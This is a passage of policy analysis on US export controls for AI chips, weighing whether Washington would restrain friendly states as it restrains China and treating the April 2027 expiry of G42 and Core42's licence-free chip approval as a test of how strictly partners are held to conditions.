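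The November rule shows that Washington will accept some losses to keep chips from an adversary. The rule cost American companies sales and annoyed friendly governments, and Washington went ahead despite opposition inside the administration. But the rule is an easy case because it helps the United States compete with China. It does not show that Washington would make the same effort to stop a friend from training a model for itself.

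The other reply is that a superpower may enforce a rule against its friends if it fears the technology enough, as the United States and the Soviet Union both eventually did with nuclear weapons. China would have to share the fear, since an American government that restrained its partners while China armed its own would expect to fall behind. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, so that degree of fear does not yet seem to guide American policy.

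The approval that lets G42 and Core42 buy chips without a licence expires on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. The Bureau's decision will be an early sign of how strictly Washington treats its partners. Like the annual certificates for Pakistan, the expiry date puts the burden on the government that wants the favour to continue. A renewal after a published review of where the chips went and who used them would suggest that the conditions matter. If the Bureau renews the approval without a review, other partners may conclude that helping Washington against Iran matters more than meeting the conditions.
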